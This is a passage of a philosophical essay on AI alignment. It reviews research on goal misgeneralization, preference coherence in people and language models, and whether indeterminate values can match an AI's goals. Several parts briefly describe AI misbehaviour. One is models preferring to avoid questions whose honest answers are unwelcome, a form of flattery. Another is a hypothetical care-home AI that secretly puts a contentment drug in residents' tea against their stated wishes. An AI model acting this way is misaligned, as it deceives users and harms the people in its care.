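In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built the game in which an agent ignored a coin that had been moved. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at finding it.

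It is a little surprising that so few levels were enough, because a vast number of odd rules would also have fitted the mixed training, such as going for the coin only in places where it had already appeared. The agent instead learned something close to what the researchers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

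Later work made both the failure and the remedy look less simple. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent was probably running into most of its coins by accident. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* found that the 2% figure does not hold in general. In two of its three maze games, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of the levels distinguished the intended goal from the substitute, while 1% was enough in the third.

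That paper also tested a better method, in which a second program looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and trains it on them. In a game where the cheese was nearly always in the corner of the maze, this worked even when only 1% of levels were revealing. However, the method requires that revealing cases exist in training or that the program can create them, and that somebody scores them correctly. An assistant trained on ratings may not get correct scores, because the users who bring it ruinous restaurant plans can't tell good advice from flattery.

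The other older experiment is about rules that networks could learn but ordinarily don't. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) searched for networks that gave right answers in training and wrong ones elsewhere, by rewarding a network for classifying its training examples correctly and a further set of examples incorrectly. They trained two networks of the same design, starting from the same weights, on photographs of house numbers. Both classified every training picture correctly, but the one with ordinary training got 97.1% of new pictures right and the other got 28.2%.

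In a simpler task with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, they found such bad networks close to the network being trained at every stage of ordinary training they checked. Ordinary training still ended at a network that classified 98.5% of new points correctly, while the bad ones scored below 53%, little better than guessing. Belrose and Pope noticed a similar gap between the number of bad rules for addition and the rule that networks learn.

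Huang and colleagues proposed that the good networks occupy far more of the space of possible weights. The difference can be enormous because a network has so many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that if one region is twice as wide as another in each of $N$ directions, its volume is $2^N$ times as large. A search that wandered at random would therefore be much more likely to end up in the wide region.

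Researchers later tested this by choosing weights at random until they found a network that fitted the training data. One team found that such networks did worse on new cases than ordinarily trained ones, while another, using a different method, found evidence that random choice would do about as well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first team had used at most 32 training examples and the second many more. They studied small image classifiers with 30, 300 and 600 examples, and found that the advantage of ordinary training generally shrank as the number of examples increased. These results suggest that the training method does much to help networks avoid bad rules when there is little data, and that the network's design contributes more as the data increases.

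The minefield experiment is reassuring evidence that networks avoid absurd rules, but only for familiar kinds of case, because Huang and colleagues drew their new pictures from the same collection as the training pictures. Networks that avoid absurd rules on those pictures may still fail when a coin is moved or a number has more digits than the ones in training.

### People who learn from examples

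People also disagree about how to continue a pattern, more than Wittgenstein's example of the even numbers might suggest. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, asked people to imagine an organism from Mars that absorbs one substance, Zebon, and releases another, Beros. The participants guessed how much Beros would come out and then saw the true amount, which followed this rule:

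$$\text{Beros} = \begin{cases} 229.2 - 2.197 \times \text{Zebon} & \text{if Zebon} < 100 \\ -210 + 2.197 \times \text{Zebon} & \text{if Zebon} > 100 \end{cases}$$

The graph is a V with its lowest point at 100. In training, the amount of Zebon was always between 80 and 120, so participants saw only the bottom of the V. The researchers then asked participants about amounts from 50 to 75 and from 125 to 150, without telling them whether their answers were right.

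Of the 71 people who learned the training examples well enough, only 16 continued the V. Another 12 adopted a deviant rule like those Kripke described, drawing a wave as if the line changed direction every 20 units. The remaining 43 gave fairly flat answers, close to the amounts they had already seen. The V and the wave agree on every training example, but for 150 units of Zebon, the V gives about 120 units of Beros and the wave about 32.

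In the same study, people learned to sort invented words into plants and animals. Words ending in "t" were plants and words ending in "k" were animals, but nobody told the participants this. After learning that "lonsink" was an animal, they had to classify "lonsint". Someone who had found the rule would call it a plant, while someone who had memorised the words would probably call it an animal because it looks like "lonsink". Only 20 of 80 people followed the rule consistently.

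These results limit how much shared biology can explain. People with similar brains extended the same examples in at least three ways, perhaps because of very small differences in what they noticed. Even people who find the right kind of rule can extend it badly. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports that people who learn a straight-line relation tend to guess too low when they extend it. But the experimenters withheld the explanations and corrections that a teacher would normally give. A single remark that the line keeps rising would probably have brought most of the 71 people into agreement.

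### People and networks on the same problems

The best evidence comes from testing people and networks on the same new cases. In *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), people studied 14 invented instructions that stood for sequences of symbols, then interpreted new and longer combinations. They could learn a new function from as few as two examples. Recurrent networks, an older design, interpreted no more than 2.5% of the new instructions correctly.

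Lake and Baroni (2023) closed that gap in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a network on a long stream of different tasks of this kind, and it learned to combine familiar parts much as people do. But networks that succeed on such tasks can still make different mistakes from people. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026), matching each word to one symbol accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 44.4% of the errors of a network designed to behave like them. Keeping things in the order they were mentioned when the rule required reversing them accounted for another 23.3% of people's errors, but only 7.0% of the network's.

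Solvers with similar scores can also reach their correct answers by different rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with people on 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid and state the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of them and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7% of people's. The figure was about 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 19% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

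One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. A person seems unlikely to think of it, partly because the model was given numbers in place of the colours people saw.

That difference in presentation weakens the comparison, since people who had to read the grids as numbers might have found similar shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, which seems unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%, close to o3's. Beger and colleagues didn't test newer models, so the size of the gap may have changed.

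*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (October 2026) tested whether people and language models would carry a made-up verb, such as "blorked", from one sentence pattern to another. People could do this from form alone, using the regular relation between active and passive sentences. In two experiments where it was difficult or impossible to compare the new verb with a real one of similar meaning, no model applied the pattern in every case. The paper concludes that the models generalise by similarity of meaning.

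### Predicting conduct without settling content

Together, these studies give some support to worry (c), that a system will act harmfully in new cases. The networks tested have often departed from the intended rule more than people did, and sometimes in ways that people wouldn't anticipate. Good performance on familiar cases is therefore a less reliable reason to trust a network than to trust a person. An employer who watches a new bookkeeper handle twenty invoices correctly can usually expect the twenty-first to go well, even if it is for a larger amount. With a network, she would do better to test larger amounts before relying on it.

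The evidence doesn't show how much harm to expect, because a wrong sum is easy to check and drawing a wave in a psychology experiment hurts nobody. The tests also avoid questions about values, because researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Where people disagree, it is less clear what would count as a network departing from the human rule.

No such experiment can address worry (a), that no fact determines what a system wants, because some deviant rule will fit any set of right answers. Wrong answers don't help either, because they are mistakes only if the model is supposed to be adding. The same is true of the wrong answers Smith gives when he forgets to carry.

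In every case, the researchers decide which extension counts as correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They note that this is a failure if the agent was meant to collect lines. It did well if it was meant to collect yellow things, and its choices don't show which description is right. Similarly, the people who drew a wave were wrong about the formula that Herzog and Goldwater had chosen, but they extended the examples they had seen as faithfully as the people who drew a V.

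## Evidence on how stable preferences are in people and in language models

Researchers can test a person's preferences by comparing her answers with one another, since there is no independent record of what she prefers. If she really ranks three things, all her choices between them should fit that ranking, even when the questions are reworded.

### Cycles and what their absence would show

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate the basic test with a language model that helps to select military targets. Three strikes would achieve the same military result. Strike A would make civilians watch soldiers die, B would destroy an ally's tanks, and C would destroy an important religious site. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each judgment may sound reasonable, but no scale of wrongness fits all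 three, because the scores would have to satisfy

$$u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$$

Economists call preferences that form a cycle intransitive. A person with such preferences might pay a dollar to exchange one thing for another, a dollar to exchange that for a third, and another dollar to get the original back.

To measure coherence, researchers take many sets of three options and count how often the choices between pairs form a cycle. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also tests whether adding a third option that is clearly worse than the first two changes the odds of choosing one of those two over the other, which it shouldn't.

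Someone who passed all these tests and never changed her answers would have a settled ranking, but Kripke's sceptic could still question what it means. If she ranks "a child recovers" above "I receive a kayak", he would ask what makes "recovers" mean recovering rather than something that matches it only in the cases she has met so far. Her choices would also fit a person who wants the reverse and always chooses badly, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies. So Kripkean indeterminacy, if it exists, affects perfectly consistent agents too, and no test of consistency can detect it or rule it out.

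Inconsistency is a more ordinary problem. A woman who tells her assistant at noon not to order cake, and at eleven at night to order it, has no single ranking that covers both times, whatever her words mean. She might settle on one ranking by thinking it over, or more evidence might show that only one of her answers reflects what she wants. Experiments can measure this kind of inconsistency, and it is enough to make it hard for a machine to match her preferences.

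### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discovered in the early 1970s that people's choices between gambles can conflict with the prices they put on them. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives an example from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. One gamble offers an 8/9 chance of winning $4, and the other a 1/9 chance of winning $40. On average they pay about $3.56 and $4.44. People tend to choose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. Yet someone who prefers the first gamble ought to value it more.

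People sometimes choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) describes this pattern, called preference reversal, as well established. It occurs even when the two gambles pay the same on average. One explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they choose.

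A more recent experiment, in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), had people make 16 direct choices and also value the options separately. People chose the less risky gamble well over half the time, but on average they valued the riskier one more. With delayed payments, they likewise chose the earlier payment but valued the later one more. Random slips don't easily explain this, because slips alone shouldn't make typical choices and typical valuations favor different options.

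A machine that learned this woman's preferences from her choices would therefore rank the gambles in the opposite order to one that learned them from her prices. But her preferences may still be settled in some cases. She would presumably never choose a gamble with both a smaller prize and a smaller chance of winning it. The conflict arises when one gamble has the larger prize and the other has the better chance of winning, and many decisions about values involve similar trade-offs.

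Moral judgments also depend on the order in which people consider questions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed other people's. In their 2015 experiment, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who considered themselves experts on the topic, or among those who had to pause and reflect before answering.

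That result gives us less reason to hope that reflection will settle people's values, although a short pause in a survey allows little reflection. Some of the shift may come from a wish to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a trolley may feel bound to condemn pulling a lever that has the same result.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found that people often fail to notice when someone swaps the option they chose for one they rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes their original experiment. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one.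 Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and had still not reported 70% of them by the end. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the answers they had just given.

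How often people notice that their answers have been altered varies widely. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of their altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another. The lower figure came from an experiment that used a magic trick to alter a paper survey, and people don't expect answers on paper to change. The researchers suggest that people without perfect access to their own attitudes may treat their apparent answers as evidence of what they think. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, but 72% of participants missed at least one of the three alterations.

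These experiments are more direct evidence that people have a poor grasp of their own preferences than that they have none. A participant might have a real preference but forget it, or trust the experimenter's record over her own memory. However, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to like the option the experimenter swapped in more. If giving reasons for an opinion can help create it, at least some of these preferences were not firmly settled beforehand.

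In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are switched, using the kind of judgment companies use to train AI assistants. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Wu then showed each person four of the answers they had rejected as if they had chosen them. Participants missed 91% of these switches. One had chosen an answer explaining how Venus, the morning star, came to be associated with the Devil. When shown the other answer, which simply called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

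Wu concludes that training on such ratings relies on unstable preferences. The switching alone doesn't establish this, because it happened after people had chosen, and a company would normally record the original choice. A better reason for concern is that participants agreed with the existing labels for the same answers only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing about a sixth of the labels for a smaller model, or a third for a larger one, halved the margin by which it scored preferred answers above rejected ones. The usual accuracy score changed much less, so developers who watched only that score might not notice the problem.

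### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

The main evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then looked for scores that would predict the choices. In their method, each outcome has an average score $m$ and a variance $v$, which allows for wavering. A model should then choose the first of two outcomes with probability

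$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ converts the gap between the averages into a probability. For example, if the first outcome's average is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three options formed cycles, compared with the 25% that coin tossing would produce. The rankings also changed little in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them in the middle of a programming task. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

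This is good evidence of an orderly pattern, but the method removes some disorder. In close comparisons, GPT-4o often picked whichever outcome was labeled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet whichever was labeled "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, so these cases counted as ties. They argue that a model forced to choose uses a fixed letter to express indifference, and averaging did make the scores more accurate. They may well be right about close comparisons. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied philosophers, they treated order effects as a sign of instability instead of averaging them out.

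Mazeika and colleagues also used their scores to calculate how models trade one good against another. By their estimate, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant no preference. It chose the midpoint every time, but unequal values reappeared when they removed that option.

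The researchers also gave five models 180 survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. The models' ratings of job applicants' cover letters also changed when the researchers asked for reasons before a rating.

The midpoint result is compatible with the finding that forced choices are orderly, since someone who thinks two charities equally deserving might still pick the same one every time if they had to choose. But the result makes it doubtful that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person when it had other options. As with the gambles, two reasonable ways of asking yield different preferences, and there is no obvious reason to treat the ones from forced choices as the real ones.

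### One ranking or several

In 2026, Wasson and colleagues looked more closely at whether a single ranking fits a model's choices. They had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, covering all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation, which included physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They used six sets of examples and presented each set in two orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. In 36 of the 60, the model's more probable choices fitted one ranking. The model followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight, six of which came from GPT-5.2.

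Thirty-six out of 60 is much better than chance, since 21 coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 tries. But when the researchers reversed the order of the options, the results changed in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok went from ranking physical harm as the worst violation to ranking it second from last. A model that always picked the first option could produce a perfect ranking if the researchers listed the pairs in a regular order, and the opposite ranking when they reversed the options. Fitting a ranking is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing moral considerations at all, and Wasson and colleagues accept that it isn't sufficient.

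They also show that averaging can mislead. When they pooled each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to share nearly the same moral ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. They tested the models with extended reasoning switched off, and the models may be more consistent with it on.

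*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examines whether cycles in a model's preferences are just random errors around one ranking. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across seven models, a single ranking with independent random errors could explain almost none of the patterns of choice. The researchers often predicted held-out choices better by assuming that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself.

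The researchers suggest that a model absorbs the incompatible values of the many people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. That is plausible, but the models also contradicted themselves about facts. One model's answers about American cities fitted several population rankings, some of which placed Denver third and another forty-first. Denver has a definite population, so this inconsistency shows ignorance, and better training could remove it. We can't assume that there is likewise a correct answer about what the model prefers behind each inconsistent moral choice. Some moral choices were also consistent. A single ranking was enough to describe those of Gemma 4 31B, which tended to protect children and pregnant women.

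Most of these studies ask about imaginary outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models produced fewer cycles, which supports the trend in Mazeika and colleagues' results. The trend weakened when the researchers left out six models that strongly favoured the option in one position. When the tasks came from various occupations, leaving out models with this kind of bias left no clear trend.

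All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven. Given the choice, an assistant with this tendency would answer someone else's question rather than tell the woman with the restaurant about her rent. The preference is fairly stable, but its stability doesn't show what the models are trying to achieve. The pattern is consistent with wanting to spare people's feelings, get high ratings or avoid arguments. More experiments could distinguish between these explanations, although the sceptic could always propose another.

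### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Another group of researchers has measured whether models fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers scatter:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have the same total error, but only the first model always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

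One study tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the less consistent its errors were across attempts. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models. Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency.

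Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This bears on worry (c), harmful conduct in new cases. If they are right, some forms of scheming are also less likely. But they measured success at tasks with known answers, not preferences, and a system can perform inconsistently while having a definite goal, as a darts player can scatter her throws while aiming at the bullseye. They also believe that their tasks rewarded what the developers intended, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate where the reward is wrong. The reward may be wrong for an assistant trained on users' ratings.

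### Comparing people with models

Wu adapted a test of choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched, for fifteen models. After a model had compared two answers, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine of the models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, while people missed 91% of the switches in their test. But the models, unlike the people, still had their earlier words in front of them. When Wu had the models first record only a letter, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Explicit pressure to change had a much larger effect, with the typical model giving in about 91% of the time, but Wu didn't put people under the same pressure.

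Tests for cycles allow a closer comparison. Wasson and colleagues adapted their method from a study of people's moral judgments, and report that those judgments fit rankings once researchers allowed for some variation. That suggests people's moral choices are more orderly than those of the models Wasson and colleagues tested. But they consider it unsettled whether the order of the options affects models more than people, and Wang and colleagues had no human participants.

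Chawla and colleagues analysed human answers to the dilemmas about the car. One ranking, which protected the vulnerable, accounted for 59% of the choices, and another, which favoured people of high status, accounted for 26%. These answers came from many people, so the two rankings may belong to different groups of people. A model's rankings all come from one network, so its inconsistency is more like that of the woman with the cake than like a disagreement between voters.

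People and models also differ in how answering affects them. A person remembers some of what she has said and may try to stick to it. The experiments on switched choices suggest that even an answer she never gave can affect what she prefers later. Being asked about her preferences may therefore make them more settled, while a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation with the same dispositions.

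## Whether an AI's goals can match ours if neither are fully determinate

Even if no fact settles exactly what people value or exactly what an AI system aims at, some fact could still settle whether the two match. Two things can each be unsettled while the relation between them is settled. For example, a couple who haven't decided whether to spend August in Norway or Portugal may still have decided to go together. If indeterminate values and goals could never definitely match, the parity thesis would threaten the alignment target itself, because developers would be working towards something that could never definitely happen.

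Williams (2008) gives an example about names in *The price of inscrutability*. Some philosophers hold that reference is so indeterminate that nothing settles whether "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal, or whether it refers to the Eiffel Tower. Even on their view, it is settled that "Billy" doesn't refer to both, because every interpretation assigns a name just one thing.

### Truth on every reading

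To tell whether two indeterminate sets of goals definitely match, we need a rule for when a sentence is true if its words have several admissible interpretations. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making the whole language precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false.

Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are each neither definitely true nor definitely false. But "The blob is pink and red" is definitely false, because the boundaries of "pink" and "red" move together, and nobody could draw them so that the blob counted as both. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". Then "The blob is pink and small" is unsettled, because the boundary of "small" moves independently of the other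 two, and we could make both words precise in a way that includes the blob or in a way that leaves it out.

So the question is whether our values and an AI's goal are connected, like "pink" and "red", or independent, like "pink" and "small".

### Three readings of "welfare"

Suppose a care home uses an AI to plan its residents' days and tells it to promote their welfare. "Welfare" could sensibly mean at least three things: pleasure, satisfied preferences, or flourishing, which includes friendship and the use of one's abilities. These usually agree. For example, a good lunch with an old friend counts as welfare on all three readings. But one resident is writing a history of her village, which makes her miserable, though she badly wants to finish it. Another wants only to watch television alone, and enjoys it. The staff are torn about whether to encourage either of them, and the way they use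 the word "welfare" doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the AI's goal has the same three readings. If we choose a reading for our word and then, separately, a reading for the goal, there are nine pairings:

| Our word | AI's goal: pleasure | AI's goal: preferences | AI's goal: flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Match | No match | No match |
| Preferences | No match | Match | No match |
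| Flourishing | No match | No match | Match |

Only three of the nine pairings match, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the AI aims at what we mean by welfare. This doesn't mean the chance of a match is one in three, because nothing makes the pairings equally likely. Even one mismatch among a thousand pairings would keep the claim from being definitely true.

Now suppose that the AI's dispositions agree with ours. It encourages what the staff would encourage, refuses what they would refuse, and asks them about the historian and the man with the television. Whatever makes pleasure a good reading of our word "welfare" then seems to make it an equally good reading of the AI's goal. If we must therefore interpret both the same way, only the three pairings on the diagonal remain, and the AI's goal matches our meaning in all three. The AI then definitely aims at what we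 mean by welfare, even though nothing settles whether welfare is pleasure.

One change to the AI's dispositions can spoil this. The home acquires a drug that leaves people placidly content. The residents say beforehand that they don't want it, and those who take it lose interest in their friends. The staff are torn about the drug, and the original AI would ask them before using it. The altered AI puts it in the morning tea, but behaves as before in every other situation. Any reading of its goal must now count drugged contentment as a success. The pleasure reading already does, but the other two need an exception, much as quus is plus with an exception:

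| Scheme | Our word | Altered AI's goal | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Pleasure | Pleasure | Yes |
| Preferences | Satisfied preferences | Satisfied preferences, or contentment if a drug produces it | No |
| Flourishing | Flourishing | Flourishing, or contentment if a drug produces it | No |

Only one of the three rows matches, so it is no longer definitely true that the AI shares our goal. If the staff firmly rejected the drug instead of being torn, the pleasure reading of *our* word would also need an exception to exclude drugged contentment. No row would then match, and it would be definitely false that the AI shared our goal. An AI can therefore definitely be misaligned even if nobody has settled what welfare is.

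### What justifies a single scheme

The match in all three cases depends on reading our word and the AI's goal together. The case for doing so is clearest when two people speak the same language. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer objected that a rule like Fine's makes ordinary reports of speech false. If Renata says "Harry is bald" and a friend reports that she said so, the rule counts the report as true only if it is true on every way of making "bald" precise. It seems, then, that Renata must have said both that Harry has fewer than 2,003 hairs and that he has fewer than 2,004, but she said neither. Keefe, in *Supervaluationism, Indirect Speech Reports and Demonstratives*, replies that each way of making "bald" precise applies to both Renata's word and her friend's, so on each of them Renata said exactly what her friend reports.

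Renata and her friend both use the word "welfare," and this connects what they mean. An AI may also write "welfare" in its plans, but those plans don't necessarily guide what it does, so we need some other reason to interpret its goal by that word.

Quine's view of translation suggests a practical reason for saying that an AI's goal matches ours. On his view, we take a neighbour's word "rabbit" to mean what ours does because it is convenient, although a contrived translation that fit the neighbour's behaviour would be just as correct. He could therefore allow us to describe the AI's goal as welfare when its behaviour fits that description, but he would not regard the match with our goal as a further fact that we had discovered.

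The philosopher Hartry Field's account of partial reference offers another way to think about shared indeterminacy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1973 that some terms "partially refer" to each of two things, as "mass" did when Newtonians used it. His later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* applies the idea to "heavier than" before Newton, when nobody distinguished mass from weight. Mass and weight are almost perfectly correlated on the earth's surface, so the term partially referred to both without definitely referring to either. If a stone on the moon has more mass but less weight than a stone on earth, it is indeterminate whether it is "heavier" in the old sense, but if it has more of both, it is definitely heavier.

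Two merchants who have never heard of Newton might use "heavier" without distinguishing mass from weight. If we interpret each merchant separately, the word could mean either one, so their meanings match in only two of the four possible combinations. Yet if they learned the word from the same people and would apply it in the same way everywhere, it would be odd to say there is no fact about whether they mean the same thing. But one might judge sacks with a balance and the other by how far a spring stretches. On the moon, the balance would give the same result, while the spring would stretch only about a sixth as far. The merchants were always disposed to use the word differently, but trading on earth would not have revealed it. Developers who have tested an AI only in familiar situations can't rule out a similar difference between its goals and theirs.

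A critic can object that the single scheme assumes the likeness it should prove, and another of Field's examples, taken from Brandom, supports the objection. Some English speakers lose contact with the rest of us before anyone has developed the theory of complex numbers, and they later develop it themselves. We call the two square roots of −1 $i$ and $-i$, and they call them / and \\. Swapping $i$ and $-i$ throughout a mathematical sentence never changes whether it is true. So the two communities could agree about every calculation, and there would still be no fact about whether their / is our $i$. We could decide to translate one as the other, but the match would then come from our decision.

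The critic is right that agreement in use doesn't guarantee a definite match. But it does no harm that no fact settles whether / matches $i$, because every calculation comes out right either way. Field calls such questions "don't cares". If an AI would do what we would want in every possible case, whether its goal *really* matched ours would be a similar question. We would still have worry (a), that no fact settles what the system wants, but not worry (c), that it will do harm in new cases.

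On this reply, the single scheme shows only that if the contents of our goals and an AI's are both unsettled, it doesn't follow that whether they match is unsettled too. It provides no evidence that the AI's dispositions agree with ours. We have to get that evidence by studying the AI, and the tests on longer sums and moved coins give us reason not to assume agreement in new cases.

Insisting on separate readings also raises a problem. Williams shows that if an interpretation only has to get whole sentences right, we can combine two strange interpretations into a third. "Billy" might then refer to the Taj Mahal when Williams writes it and to the Great Wall of China when somebody reads it. Nothing would settle whether words keep their reference from one moment to the next, and even "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female" would not definitely be good reasoning. Williams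 finds this unacceptable and concludes that reference can't be radically indeterminate. He sees no general reason why milder indeterminacy, like that of our three readings, should have the same result.

So a woman who reasons about welfare has to interpret her use of the word "welfare" on Monday together with her use of it on Tuesday. She will probably include her neighbour's use as well, and she then needs a reason to exclude the AI's. The drug in the tea is a good reason, but the mere fact that the AI is a machine doesn't seem to be one.

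### Choosing between plans

Even a definite match leaves the AI with a goal that has three readings, and it still has to act. Suppose the care home can afford one of three plans. The first gives each resident an artificial companion so entertaining that they seldom leave their rooms. The second pays for a minibus to take them to see friends. The third hires a more expensive minibus, which leaves less money for trips. Higher scores are better:

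| Plan | Pleasure | Preferences | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companions | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Minibus | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Expensive minibus | 4 | 4 | 5 |

One plan is definitely better than another if it scores higher in all three columns, because a claim that is true on every reading is definitely true. The minibus scores higher than the expensive minibus in all three, so the AI can reject the expensive minibus without knowing what welfare is. It can't rank the companions against the minibus, because the companions are better on the first reading and worse on the other two.

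Averaging the scores would not settle which plan is best, because we have no basis for saying how much pleasure is worth a unit of flourishing. In the current units, the minibus has the highest average, about 5.7, and the companions have the lowest, about 3.3. If we measured pleasure in units a tenth of the size, the companions would score 90, 0 and 1 and have the highest average. The minibus would still be definitely better than the expensive one, since changing the units never changes which of two plans scores higher in a column.

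Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not rank every pair of outcomes. He starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One of them concerns four principles:

- Some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
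- Making existing people better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- For any well-off group, there is some larger, worse-off group such that levelling everyone to a given point in between would be at least as good.
- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

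Each principle sounds reasonable, but no complete ranking satisfies all four. They compare lives by how well they go, so the principles would still conflict even if we settled on one meaning of "welfare".

One of Eckersley's remedies is a partial ranking like the one in the table, which leaves some pairs unranked. Another is to give each comparison a probability, such as 70% that one outcome is better than another. He proves a limit on how far this helps. If $n$ principles form a circle that no ranking can satisfy, every ranking breaks at least one of them. The probabilities of breaking each principle must therefore add up to at least 1, so

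$$\text{the largest probability of breaking a principle} \ge \frac{1}{n}$$

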